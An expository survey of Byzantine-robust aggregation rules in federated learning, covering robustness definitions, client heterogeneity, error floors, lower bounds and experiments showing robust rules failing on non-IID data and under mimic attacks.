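# Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning When Clients Differ and Some Are Noisy or Adversarial: What Theory Settles and What It Leaves Open

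## Federated training, unlike clients and robust aggregation rules

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or factory sensors. Each client computes on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the text they type are useful for training but often too private or too large to collect in one place.

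Training proceeds in rounds. The model is a list of numbers, written θ. At the start of round t the server sends the current model θₜ to the clients. Client i has a loss ℒᵢ(θ), which measures how badly the model does on that client's data, and it computes the gradient gᵢ = ∇ℒᵢ(θₜ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It sends gᵢ to the server. The server averages the gradients it receives and moves the model a small step the other way:

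θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n,

where n is the number of clients and γ is the learning rate. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by how much data it holds, a refinement that most of the robustness theory drops. Their faster variant, federated averaging, samples a fraction of the clients in each round and lets each take many local steps before it reports, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. Most of the theorems on robustness start from the bare version, with every client present and one exact gradient from each.

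Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single misbehaving client can make the average of all clients' messages equal any vector U. With n clients, the attacker submits nU minus the sum of the other clients' messages. The same result holds for any linear combination in which all the weights are non-zero, because the attacker can divide by its own weight. The attacker needs to know the other messages to produce U exactly, but it can wreck the training without knowing them by sending a vector large enough to swamp the rest.

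### How clients depart from the ideal

In the ideal case, every client follows the protocol and holds a random sample of the same data. Real clients depart from this in several ways, which the theory treats very differently.

In the mildest case, all clients are honest but hold different data. One person's phone data is not representative of everyone's, and McMahan and colleagues took such non-IID data to be a defining feature of federated learning. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of difference: label skew (one client sees mostly cats, another mostly dogs), feature shift (the same objects seen through different cameras), concept shift (the same input has different labels on different clients) and differences in the quantity of data.

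A poisoned client also follows the protocol, but its data or labels are wrong, through malice or carelessness. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of a spam filter that an organisation trains on its users' mail, where some users mark spam as legitimate. Such a client can do only limited damage in one round, because it still computes the gradient of a real loss. Peng and colleagues express this limit as a bound A on the distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average gradient. They prove that the bound holds for softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, and observe it in experiments on neural networks. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) distinguishes clients whose whole dataset an attacker can corrupt from clients where only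 a fraction is exposed, and proves that wholly corruptible clients do more harm when the clients' data differ.

A Byzantine client may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing, where it has meant arbitrary misbehaviour since the early 1980s, and it covers a crashed phone as well as a deliberate attacker. The theory assumes the worst case, in which the f Byzantine clients collude, know the aggregation rule and see what every honest client sends. No bound like A applies to them. They can also change their behaviour during training, whereas the poisoned clients in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) must commit to a corrupted dataset before the first round. The theory does usually assume that the same f clients stay Byzantine throughout. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi,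 2021) shows that if a different group can turn Byzantine in each round, no algorithm converges to the optimum when the honest gradients are noisy.

A poisoned client is a special case of a Byzantine client, so a defence against Byzantine clients also covers poisoned ones, though it may be more conservative than necessary. The server should still learn from honest clients whose data differ, but it receives only vectors, so it cannot easily distinguish these clients from attackers. An honest client with rare data sends a vector far from the others, as does a clumsy attacker, while a careful attacker keeps its vector within the normal variation among honest clients.

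### The rules

An aggregation rule is the function F that the server uses to combine n vectors x₁, …, xₙ into one. Below, ‖x‖ is the length of a vector x, and [x]ₖ is its k-th coordinate.

- Mean: F = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n.
- Coordinate-wise median: [F]ₖ = median([x₁]ₖ, …, [xₙ]ₖ). The server takes the middle value separately in each coordinate, so the output need not equal any client's vector.
- Trimmed mean: in each coordinate k, sort the values as x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, drop the f largest and the f smallest, and average what remains: [F]ₖ = (x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎)/(n − 2f).
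- Geometric median: F = the point v that minimises ‖v − x₁‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖. In one dimension this is the ordinary median. In higher dimensions it has no closed formula, and the server approximates it by iteration.
- Krum: give client i the score s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f vectors xⱼ nearest to xᵢ (counting xᵢ itself), and output the vector with the lowest score.
- Centred clipping: start from a guess v, usually the previous round's output, and compute F = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖). Each vector pulls the guess towards itself, but none pulls with a force greater than the radius τ.

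Krum's restriction to near neighbours looks fussy, and Blanchard and colleagues explain why they need it. Suppose the server instead picked the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two attackers can beat that rule together. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole cloud away from the honest clients, and the other sits at the new centre and wins. Ignoring the farthest vectors breaks the trick. (Their original score used the n − f − 2 nearest vectors; later analyses use the version above.)

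In a small example, four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one attacker sends 100, so n = 5 and f = 1. The target is the honest mean, 2.5. The plain mean is 110/5 = 22, and the median is 3. The trimmed mean drops 1 and 100 and averages the rest, which also gives 3. Krum outputs either 2 or 3, which tie for the best score. Centred clipping with v = 2 and τ = 2 clips the attacker's deviation from 98 to 2 and gives 2.8. If the attacker sent a million instead, only the plain mean would change.

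### What "robust" means

Before 2023 each rule tended to come with its own definition of success. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed the one that most later work adopts. Take f < n/2. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them with average x̄,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², with the sum over the members of S.

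For any n − f of the vectors, which could be the honest ones, the squared distance between the rule's output and their average must be at most κ times their variance. The permitted error therefore grows in proportion to the spread of the honest updates. If all the honest clients send the same update, the variance is zero and the rule must return that update exactly, whatever the attackers send.

The word "any" matters because the server does not know which vectors are honest. In the earlier example of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3. If 100 is the attack, the median differs from the honest mean of 2.5 by 0.5, and the honest variance is 1.25, so the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.2. If 100 instead came from an honest client with unusual data and 1 came from the attacker, the honest mean is 27.25, the median misses it by more than 24, and the ratio is about 0.333. A robust rule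 has to be acceptable in both cases, since the server receives the same five numbers in each.

That second figure is just under the lower bound on κ for every rule. Allouah and colleagues prove that κ is at least f/(n − 2f), which is 1/3 for five clients and one attacker. Their argument uses n − f zeros and f ones. If the honest clients are all the zeros, their variance is zero and the rule must output 0. But the honest clients could instead be the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros. The inputs are the same, so the rule still outputs 0. The honest mean is now f/(n − f) and the variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so the ratio of squared error to variance is f/(n − 2f).

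In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define κ as the largest ratio of squared error to variance that a rule can suffer, so each rule has a single κ rather than any constant that bounds this ratio. They also tighten the known bound for Krum and give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors instead of taking one, and practitioners had long preferred it without a guarantee. The table gives the proved upper bounds, with values for 20 clients of which 2 are Byzantine.

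| Rule | Upper bound on κ | n = 20, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | none (κ is infinite) | ∞ |
| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise median, geometric median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.1 |
| Krum | (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.6 |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − f vectors | (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))² | 2.6 |
| Best conceivable rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 |

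These are worst-case guarantees whose constants are probably loose, so how κ changes as attackers become rare is more informative than the ranking. The trimmed mean's κ shrinks towards zero with f/n. The κ of the two medians and Krum does not, and better proofs could not change this, because when honest clients are split evenly between two values, one attacker can move the output to one of them, however many clients there are. Mixing the updates before aggregating them, by bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing, fixes much of this problem.

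The table omits centred clipping because Karimireddy and colleagues analysed it under a different definition, which bounds the average error over random inputs. Their guarantee holds only when at most a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, and they did not try to optimise its constant of 4,000. Boudou and colleagues use a stricter version of (f, κ)-robustness that replaces the total variance with the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix (the variance in the direction where it is greatest), so values of κ from the two versions are not interchangeable.

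### How far honest clients spread

A bound of κ times the variance is useful only if something limits the variance. The objective in robust training is the honest average loss, ℒ(θ) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ ℒᵢ(θ), summed over the honest clients. The usual assumption, G-dissimilarity, puts one ceiling on the spread of their gradients, for every possible model θ:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≤ G².

The convenient assumption that the variance of honest clients' gradients stays below a fixed bound G² fails even for simple least-squares regression. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) show this in *Robust Distributed Learning* with two honest clients who fit a line through the origin. Each holds a single data point (a, b), and the loss is ½(θa − b)². The first client's point is (1, 0), so its loss is ½θ² and its gradient is θ. The second client's point is (0, 1), so its loss is ½ for every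 θ and its gradient is 0. The mean gradient is θ/2, each client's gradient differs from it by θ/2, and the variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² when θ is large enough.

Their remedy is (G, B)-dissimilarity, which they borrow from the literature on training without attackers. It lets the spread grow along with the mean gradient:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖².

In the two-client example, the squared mean gradient is also θ²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 satisfy the condition with equality. G limits the disagreement where the mean gradient is zero, and B limits how fast it can grow as the mean gradient grows. Setting B = 0 gives the older assumption.

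The older assumption, uniform G-dissimilarity, is still in use despite the counterexample. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) describes it as standard in the field, and *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) counts both forms of dissimilarity among the standard assumptions.

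### From one round to a trained model

A few terms from optimisation connect the error in one round to the error at the end of training. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, ‖∇ℒ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ′)‖ ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖, so the effect of a short enough step is predictable. A stationary point is a model where the gradient is zero, which may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. For deep networks, theorems usually guarantee only that training finds an approximate stationary point. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires 2μ(ℒ(θ) − ℒ_min) ≤ ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² for some μ > 0, where ℒ_min is the lowest value of the loss, so a small gradient guarantees a nearly minimal loss. Least-squares regression satisfies this condition, but deep networks in general do not.

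Now let the server replace the mean with an (f, κ)-robust rule and take steps of size 1/L. Smoothness implies that a step lowers the honest average loss whenever the squared error of the aggregate is smaller than ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖². Under (G, B)-dissimilarity that squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇ℒ(θ)‖². So, provided κB² < 1, progress is certain as long as

‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² > κG²/(1 − κB²).

Below that level the attackers can cancel the progress. The right-hand side is an error floor, the part of the error that remains however long training runs. Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared gradient, averaged over the rounds, falls to this floor or below it. For the trimmed mean with 20 clients and 2 attackers, the bound κ = 0.84 gives a floor of 0.84G² when B = 0, which rises to about 5.4G² when B = 1. The same calculation gives no bound on the error for the median at B = 1, because the median's bound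 on κ is above 1.

The breakdown point is the fraction of Byzantine clients at which no algorithm can bound the error. With a uniform bound G, it is one half, because beyond that the attackers could pass for the honest majority. Under (G, B)-dissimilarity, it drops to 1/(2 + B²).

When honest clients hold similar data, G and B are small, so the error floor is low, and the guarantees hold with nearly half the clients adversarial. But federated learning exists largely for cases where clients' data differ, and the guarantees weaken as those differences grow.

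## Failures on class-split data with no attacker or a copying attacker

Robust rules can fail on non-IID data even when every client is honest. In an example from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, an odd number of clients each hold a single number, −1 for odd-numbered clients and +1 for even-numbered ones. With 21 clients, eleven send −1 and ten send +1, so the mean is −1/21, or about −0.05. Both medians are −1. Krum also picks −1, because each client that sends −1 has one more identical neighbour than a client that sends +1.

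None of this violates the robustness guarantee. The squared error is about 0.91 times the variance, while the proved bounds on κ are 4 for the two medians and 5.8 for Krum, even at f = 0. So a rule can satisfy the guarantee and still ignore ten honest clients out of 21. If the clients' data stay the same, it ignores the same ten in every round, and the errors never average out. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule must avoid the Byzantine clients and also use all the honest ones about equally often.

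Centred clipping does much better. Starting from the bad guess v = −1 with radius τ = 1, it moves to −0.52 in the first round and −0.30 in the second, and settles at about −0.09. The small remaining error comes from clipping the +1 clients, and a radius of 2 would have given the exact mean in the first round. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists bias among the weaknesses of centred clipping and proposes a different loss to reduce it.

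### Rare digits and no attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues then tested the rules on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with 20 clients and no attackers. (Their appendix lists 24 clients for the same experiment.) They removed images so that each digit was about half as common as the one before, then sorted the rest by digit and divided them in order into equal parts, one per client. With 20 clients, about ten hold only the most common digit and about five hold the next. The six rarest digits together make up little more than one client's share of the images.

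The table gives test accuracy in per cent for this experiment and for the mimic attack, which comes next.

| Rule | No attacker, IID | No attacker, non-IID | Mimic attack, IID | Mimic attack, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 92.92 | 78.93 |
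| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 93.16 | 91.53 |

The scores of 80% or 90% without an attacker are worse than they may look, because the researchers thinned the test images in the same way as the training images. A model that recognised only the two most common digits would score about 75% on these test images, and one that recognised only the top three would score about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the models had learned the top two or three digits and ignored the rest. Such a model would score at most 30% on a test set with equally many of each digit.

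The median, for example, fails because about half the clients send gradients close to zero once the model recognises the most common digit. The middle value in each coordinate then tends to be close to zero too, so training nearly stops before the model has learned the rare digits. One or two clients with rare digits cannot shift the median, however large their gradients. The mean avoids this problem because every client holds the same number of images, so every image counts equally.

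Noisy gradients can cause the same fault on IID data, for instance when each client computes its gradient from a single image. Larger batches cure it there. If a client averages over b images, and σ² is the variance of the gradient from one image, the expected squared distance between its gradient and the honest average gradient is

σ²/b + ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖².

On IID data the second term is essentially zero, so with large batches all the clients send nearly the same vector and any reasonable rule returns it. On class-split data the second term is large and does not depend on b. With a larger batch, a client that holds only sevens just estimates the gradient for sevens more precisely. *BOBA* (Bao and He, 2022) calls the two terms inner and outer deviation. Momentum, which averages a client's gradients over successive rounds, also reduces only the inner deviation.

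### The mimic attack

The mimic attack exploits the same weakness when the classes are balanced. The f Byzantine clients pick an honest client and send copies of its updates. With 25 clients, five of them attackers, the server receives one honest client's update six times, so that update makes up 24% of the messages instead of the 5% it would make up if only the 20 honest clients sent updates.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that no filter can remove these messages, because each one is exactly what an honest client sent. The server cannot tell which of the six is the original. It could treat duplicates as suspicious, but honest clients with similar data also send similar updates, and attackers could add a little noise to their copies. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) proposes a rule that penalises clients whose nearest neighbours are too similar, but does not test it against mimicry.

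The attackers can copy any honest client, but copying some does more harm than copying others. In the version that Karimireddy and colleagues implemented, the attackers watch the honest messages for about one pass through the data and estimate the direction in which those messages vary most. They then copy whichever client's message lies farthest along this direction.

A second toy example, from their appendix, shows how strongly copies of one client can pull the median toward that client. Each honest client sends a long vector whose coordinates are +1 or −1 by independent coin tosses, so the expected mean is zero in every coordinate. With 20 honest clients and no attackers, the coordinate-wise median agrees with any given client in about 59% of the coordinates, counting ties as half. Adding five copies of that client raises this to about 92%. In their simulations of this example, Krum and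 both medians had larger errors than the plain mean at every setting they tried.

The MNIST test used 20 honest clients and five attackers, and each digit was equally common. It ran for only 600 rounds instead of 4,500, which is probably why even the mean stays near 93%. On IID data the attack does little harm, since copying a typical client adds nothing unusual. On class-split data, only about two honest clients hold each digit, so the five copies and the original update form by far the largest group. Accuracy falls to 37.33% with Krum, 64.27% with the coordinate-wise median and 78.93% with the geometric median. The results for Krum and the geometric median varied by 7 to 9 points over three repetitions, so the exact gaps between these rules are unreliable, but all three do much worse than no defence. Centred clipping stays at 91.53%, although one client in five is Byzantine and its guarantee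 covers only one in ten.

The mean still works because a copying attacker sends no huge messages. Bao and He bound the effect of copying on it. If p̄ is the average class mix among honest clients and p* is the copied client's mix, the copies shift the overall mix by (f/n)(p* − p̄), so the absolute changes across classes sum to at most 2f/n. With five attackers in 25, copying moves at most a fifth of the total weight between classes. Bao and He point out that a rule that is fair to honest clients has to accept this error, because it must keep any message an honest client could have sent.

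Karimireddy and colleagues' own remedy is bucketing, which averages small random groups of updates before the rule sees them.

### Suppressing outliers is not estimating a mean

Most robust rules were built to stop a few outlying vectors from moving the output far. Training requires an estimate of the honest mean, however, and on non-IID data the outlying vectors from honest clients are part of that mean. The plain mean has no bias against these vectors, but it also has no resistance to attack. Replacing it with the median adds that resistance but biases the estimate towards whatever most clients have in common.

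Bao and He define a rule as unbiased if it returns the honest mean when there are no Byzantine clients and no sampling noise. They tested the common rules on MNIST with 100 honest clients, each holding images of only a few digits. They set the rules to tolerate 16 attackers, although there were none. They measured overall accuracy and each digit's recall, the share of its images that the model recognises, and recorded the largest drop in recall for any one digit compared with plain averaging.

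| Rule, no attackers | Accuracy (%) | Largest drop in one digit's recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.7 | – |
| Krum | 42.4 | 93.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.7 | 75.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.7 | 72.3 |
| MultiKrum | 89.3 | 20.1 |
| Geometric median | 90.2 | 6.1 |

MultiKrum's overall accuracy is only 1.4 points below the mean's, a gap that would pass unnoticed in most evaluations, but its recall on one digit has dropped by 20 points. The trimmed mean has the smallest proved bound on κ of the robust rules here, yet its recall on one digit is still very low.

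The geometric median does far better here than in the test by Karimireddy and colleagues, probably because no digit dominates. It equals the shared vector when half of the vectors are identical, but stays near the middle of the vectors when the clients form many groups of similar size.

An attacker can also benefit from looking more typical than the honest clients. In a 20-client run where the Byzantine clients trained on flipped labels, Karimireddy and colleagues found that Krum almost always selected a Byzantine client. Those clients had access to the whole dataset, while each honest client held a narrow slice of it. This is probably because the poisoned gradients lay close together near the centre of all the clients' gradients, where Krum tends to select.

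### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The pattern persists for Krum and the coordinate-wise median. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Krum averaged only 26% to 28% accuracy across their attacks, less than the coordinate-wise median. They explain that Krum can jump between groups of honest clients or settle on an attacker placed between them. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, when 30% of the clients send updates that stay within the honest clients' normal variation. Plain averaging reached 35.5% accuracy, the median 23.4% and MultiKrum 20.2%.

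Those figures do not show which clients lose performance, but *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measures this on three medical datasets split by actual hospital or region: heart disease (four clients), breast cancer survival (six) and skin lesions (six). The table shows results when the server guards against one attacker but every client is honest. Each cell gives the overall score, then the worst-served client's score. The scores are accuracy for heart disease, the percentage of patient pairs ranked correctly by survival for breast cancer, and accuracy averaged over classes for skin lesions.

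| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 43.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 / 69.8 | 79.2 / 65.6 | 44.3 / 37.1 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 65.8 | 79.7 / 64.4 | 44.2 / 37.8 |
| Krum | too few clients | 69.0 / 51.1 | 23.2 / 17.7 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 70.7 | 81.9 / 64.3 | 49.4 / 43.5 |

The medians and centred clipping gave the least influence to the clients with the most unusual updates, which were not always the smallest clients. In the heart data, the client with the least influence was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 30 training patients. The median cut its influence to about half of an equal share, yet the lowest accuracy at any hospital was higher than under the mean, so less influence need not mean less accuracy. In the skin data, the medians reduced the influence of the largest centre,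 which holds 53.4% of the training images, and the smallest centre's accuracy rose from 76.6% under the mean to 91.3% under the geometric median. "Minority" in this setting therefore has to mean a minority among the updates, which may represent most of the patients.

Weighting clients by how much data they hold creates the opposite problem. In the skin data, the largest centre then has more than half the total weight, so the weighted median returns that centre's update, just as the median returns −1 in the ±1 example. The second-largest centre's accuracy fell from 74.3% under the weighted mean to 43.1% under the weighted median.

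An attack can also hurt one client while barely changing the average. Malkani had the attacker send the honest mean shifted by one standard deviation in every coordinate. On the heart data, this was the mildest attack on average. With mean aggregation it barely affected the worst-served honest hospital, but that hospital lost 9.5 points with the median and 8.6 with the geometric median. All of these models are linear (the skin model uses features from a fixed image network), so the results do not establish how large the effect is when clients train a deep network together.

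A class can be lost for reasons other than the robust rule. *FedLTLib* (2026), a benchmark for data with many rare classes, finds that plain averaging often scores near zero on the rare classes of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. MNIST is easy enough that the mean learns even scarce digits, so the contrast with robust rules is unusually clear there. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found poor detection of rare network attacks under the median, but its clients were IID and most of the damage came with the noise added for privacy.

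There is also evidence that the failure without attackers can be avoided. Ergisi and colleagues mixed each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the aggregation rules. On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 with no attack, the median reached 60.0% accuracy and Krum 59.6%, against 59.3% for the plain mean. Mixing did not solve the problem under attack. When three of the ten clients reversed the sign of their gradients and all clients used momentum, the plain mean reached 52.5%, the median 43.5% and Krum 32.9%. When the attackers sent large reversed gradients instead, the plain mean fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

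Mixing still produces a single shared model, which may fit some clients badly even when the server estimates the mean accurately. Ditto addresses this separate problem by training a personal model for each client alongside the shared one.

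## Two indistinguishable groups of honest clients: the lower bound and the breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues proved that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), because the server cannot identify which messages are honest. Suppose five clients send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and one of them is Byzantine. A robust rule must output 0 because the 10 may be the attack. If one of the 0s is Byzantine instead, the honest messages are 0, 0, 0 and 10, with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 18.75. The squared error is then 6.25, a third of the variance.

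The size of the odd message doesn't affect κ, because replacing 10 with 1,000 multiplies the squared error and the variance by the same amount. The smallest possible κ does grow with the number of attackers. For 20 clients it is 0.125 with two attackers, 0.33 with four, 0.75 with six and 2 with eight. With ten attackers, no finite κ is possible. If ten clients send 0 and ten send 1, either group could be the honest one. Each group has zero variance, so a finite κ would require the rule to output both 0 and 1.

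These are errors in a single round. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023 that running many rounds does not solve the problem in general when the data are non-IID. The server cannot rely on the errors to cancel, or on a long record to reveal which clients to distrust. They also proved that training can become impossible well before half the clients are Byzantine.

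### Two honest groups with different best models

The proof divides the clients into three groups with quadratic losses. The losses depend on a fixed vector z and on positive numbers α and β, which set their curvature.

- f clients have the loss (α/2)‖θ − z‖², which is lowest at z.
- n − 2f clients have the loss (β/2)‖θ‖², which is lowest at 0.
- f clients have the loss (α/2)‖θ‖², which is also lowest at 0.

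The middle group is always honest. Either the clients that prefer z are honest and the last f are Byzantine, or the other way round. The Byzantine clients behave as if the loss in the list were their own, so in every round the server receives the same messages in both cases, whatever algorithm it runs. Sending entire loss functions would not help. The attackers never need to send a false gradient, so a poisoned client could do the same damage if an attacker were free to choose its data.

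The best model is 0 if the last two groups are honest. If the first two are honest, it is

θ\* = fα · z / (fα + (n − 2f)β).

The server must return one model, and any model is at least ‖θ\*‖/2 from one of these two optima. The honest average loss has the same curvature in both cases, (fα + (n − 2f)β)/(n − f). Therefore, in at least one case, the excess loss (the honest average loss minus its minimum) is at least one eighth of this curvature times ‖θ\*‖².

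The honest clients must satisfy (G, B)-dissimilarity, which determines how far apart the two optima can be. If B = 0, the curvatures α and β must be equal, because only then do the gradients of two clients differ by the same vector at every θ, which keeps their variance constant. G then limits the distance between the clients' minima. Karimireddy and colleagues had already used such losses, with equal curvature and different minima, to prove a lower bound of order (f/n)G² under the uniform assumption.

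If B is positive, the clients' losses can also differ in curvature, which helps the attackers. A client with a nearly flat loss sends small gradients and has little influence on where the optimum lies. In the extreme case β = 0, the n − 2f clients in the middle have constant losses and no influence at all. That leaves f honest clients and f Byzantine ones, which pull equally hard towards different points, so the attackers are effectively half of the clients that influence the result.

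The breakdown point follows from how large B must be to allow this. Suppose f honest clients send a vector g and the other n − 2f honest clients send 0. The honest mean is fg/(n − f) and the variance is f(n − 2f)‖g‖²/(n − f)², so the variance is (n − 2f)/f times the squared length of the mean. The dissimilarity condition permits this for every g if B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, which is the same as

f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

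At or above this fraction, Allouah and colleagues let β shrink towards zero while ‖z‖² grows in proportion to 1/β. The losses still satisfy the same G and B, but the two optima move arbitrarily far apart, so no algorithm can bound the error.

Below this fraction β cannot be arbitrarily small, and the distance between the optima is limited. Allouah and colleagues chose α, β and z to make the error as large as they could, and obtained the following bound for an honest average loss whose curvature is at least μ > 0 in every direction:

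excess loss ≥ (1/8μ) · fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

For non-convex losses, the corresponding lower bound on the squared gradient is ¼ · fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

The table evaluates their construction for 20 clients, four of them Byzantine, with G² = 1 and μ = 1.

| B² | Curvature α | Curvature β | Distance between the two optima | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) | Unavoidable excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
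| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1/2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2.9 | 3.9 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | approaches 0 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |

The row for B² = 2 is easy to check in one dimension. Four clients have losses with curvature 3, minimized at 4/3, and twelve have losses with curvature 1/3, minimized at 0. If these sixteen are honest, the best model is 1. If the four clients with losses minimized at 4/3 are Byzantine, the best model is 0. The server can do no better than return ½, which has an excess loss of 1/8 in either case.

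With four attackers among 20 clients, the floor triples as B² rises from 0 to 2 and becomes infinite at B² = 3. This is a worst-case result, so some losses with a given G and B are this hard, but a particular dataset with the same G and B may be much easier.

### Robust gradient descent nearly reaches the bound

The matching upper bound is the error floor of robust gradient descent, κG²/(1 − κB²), which can be derived in a few lines. Let Rₜ be the output of the aggregation rule in round t, and let the server take steps of size 1/L. Smoothness gives

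ℒ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ ℒ(θₜ) − (1/2L)‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² + (1/2L)‖Rₜ − ∇ℒ(θₜ)‖².

The last term contains the squared error of the rule, which is at most κG² + κB²‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖². Substituting this and rearranging gives

(1 − κB²)‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG² + 2L(ℒ(θₜ) − ℒ(θₜ₊₁)).

When these inequalities are averaged over T rounds, all the losses cancel except the first and the last. If κB² < 1, dividing by 1 − κB² gives

average of ‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(ℒ(θ₀) − ℒ_min)/((1 − κB²)T).

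The second term vanishes as training continues, which leaves the floor. The argument needs κB² < 1 because otherwise the rule's error can be as large as the gradient itself, and the attackers could make the rule output zero in every round. Under the PL condition the same steps give a bound on the final excess loss:

ℒ(θ_T) − ℒ_min ≤ κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) + e^(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)T) · (ℒ(θ₀) − ℒ_min).

If a rule had the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 would be equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²), so robust gradient descent would work at every fraction of attackers below the breakdown point. The quantity κG²/(1 − κB²) would equal fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f), as in the lower bound. The upper and lower bounds would then differ only by a factor of four, with constants of 1/(2μ) and 1/(8μ) for the excess loss, and 1 and ¼ for the squared gradient.

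Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with this smallest κ. Nearest-neighbour mixing brings several common rules within a constant factor of it, which is enough for an error floor of the right order but not for the full breakdown point. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) come closer with a rule related to centred clipping. It has κ = 2f/(n − 3f), so the guarantee requires f/n < 1/(3 + 2B²). For 20 clients and B² = 2, the lower bound allows up to four attackers, while the guarantee covers two with this rule and one with the trimmed mean.

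Gaucher and colleagues also generalize the upper bound. They treat the output of a robust rule as an inexact gradient, with a fixed error of up to κG² and a relative error of up to κB² times the squared gradient. Existing theorems about gradient descent with inexact gradients then give an error floor of the same order, without further reference to attackers. They find it somewhat surprising that, with exact gradients, the server does not need to keep track of which client sent what. This changes when the gradients are noisy.

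The 2023 lower bound left a gap for rules with a larger κ. For example, a rule might have a κ of 4, while the bound for all algorithms corresponds to a κ of 0.125. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, closed this gap up to constants. For any κ with κB² < 1, they constructed a training problem and an (f, κ)-robust rule for which the squared gradient stays on the order of κG²/(1 − κB²), with or without momentum. In every round, their rule makes the largest error κ allows, in a direction that pushes the model away from the optimum. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar idea, with two problems that have different minima and a robust rule that returns the same vector in both.

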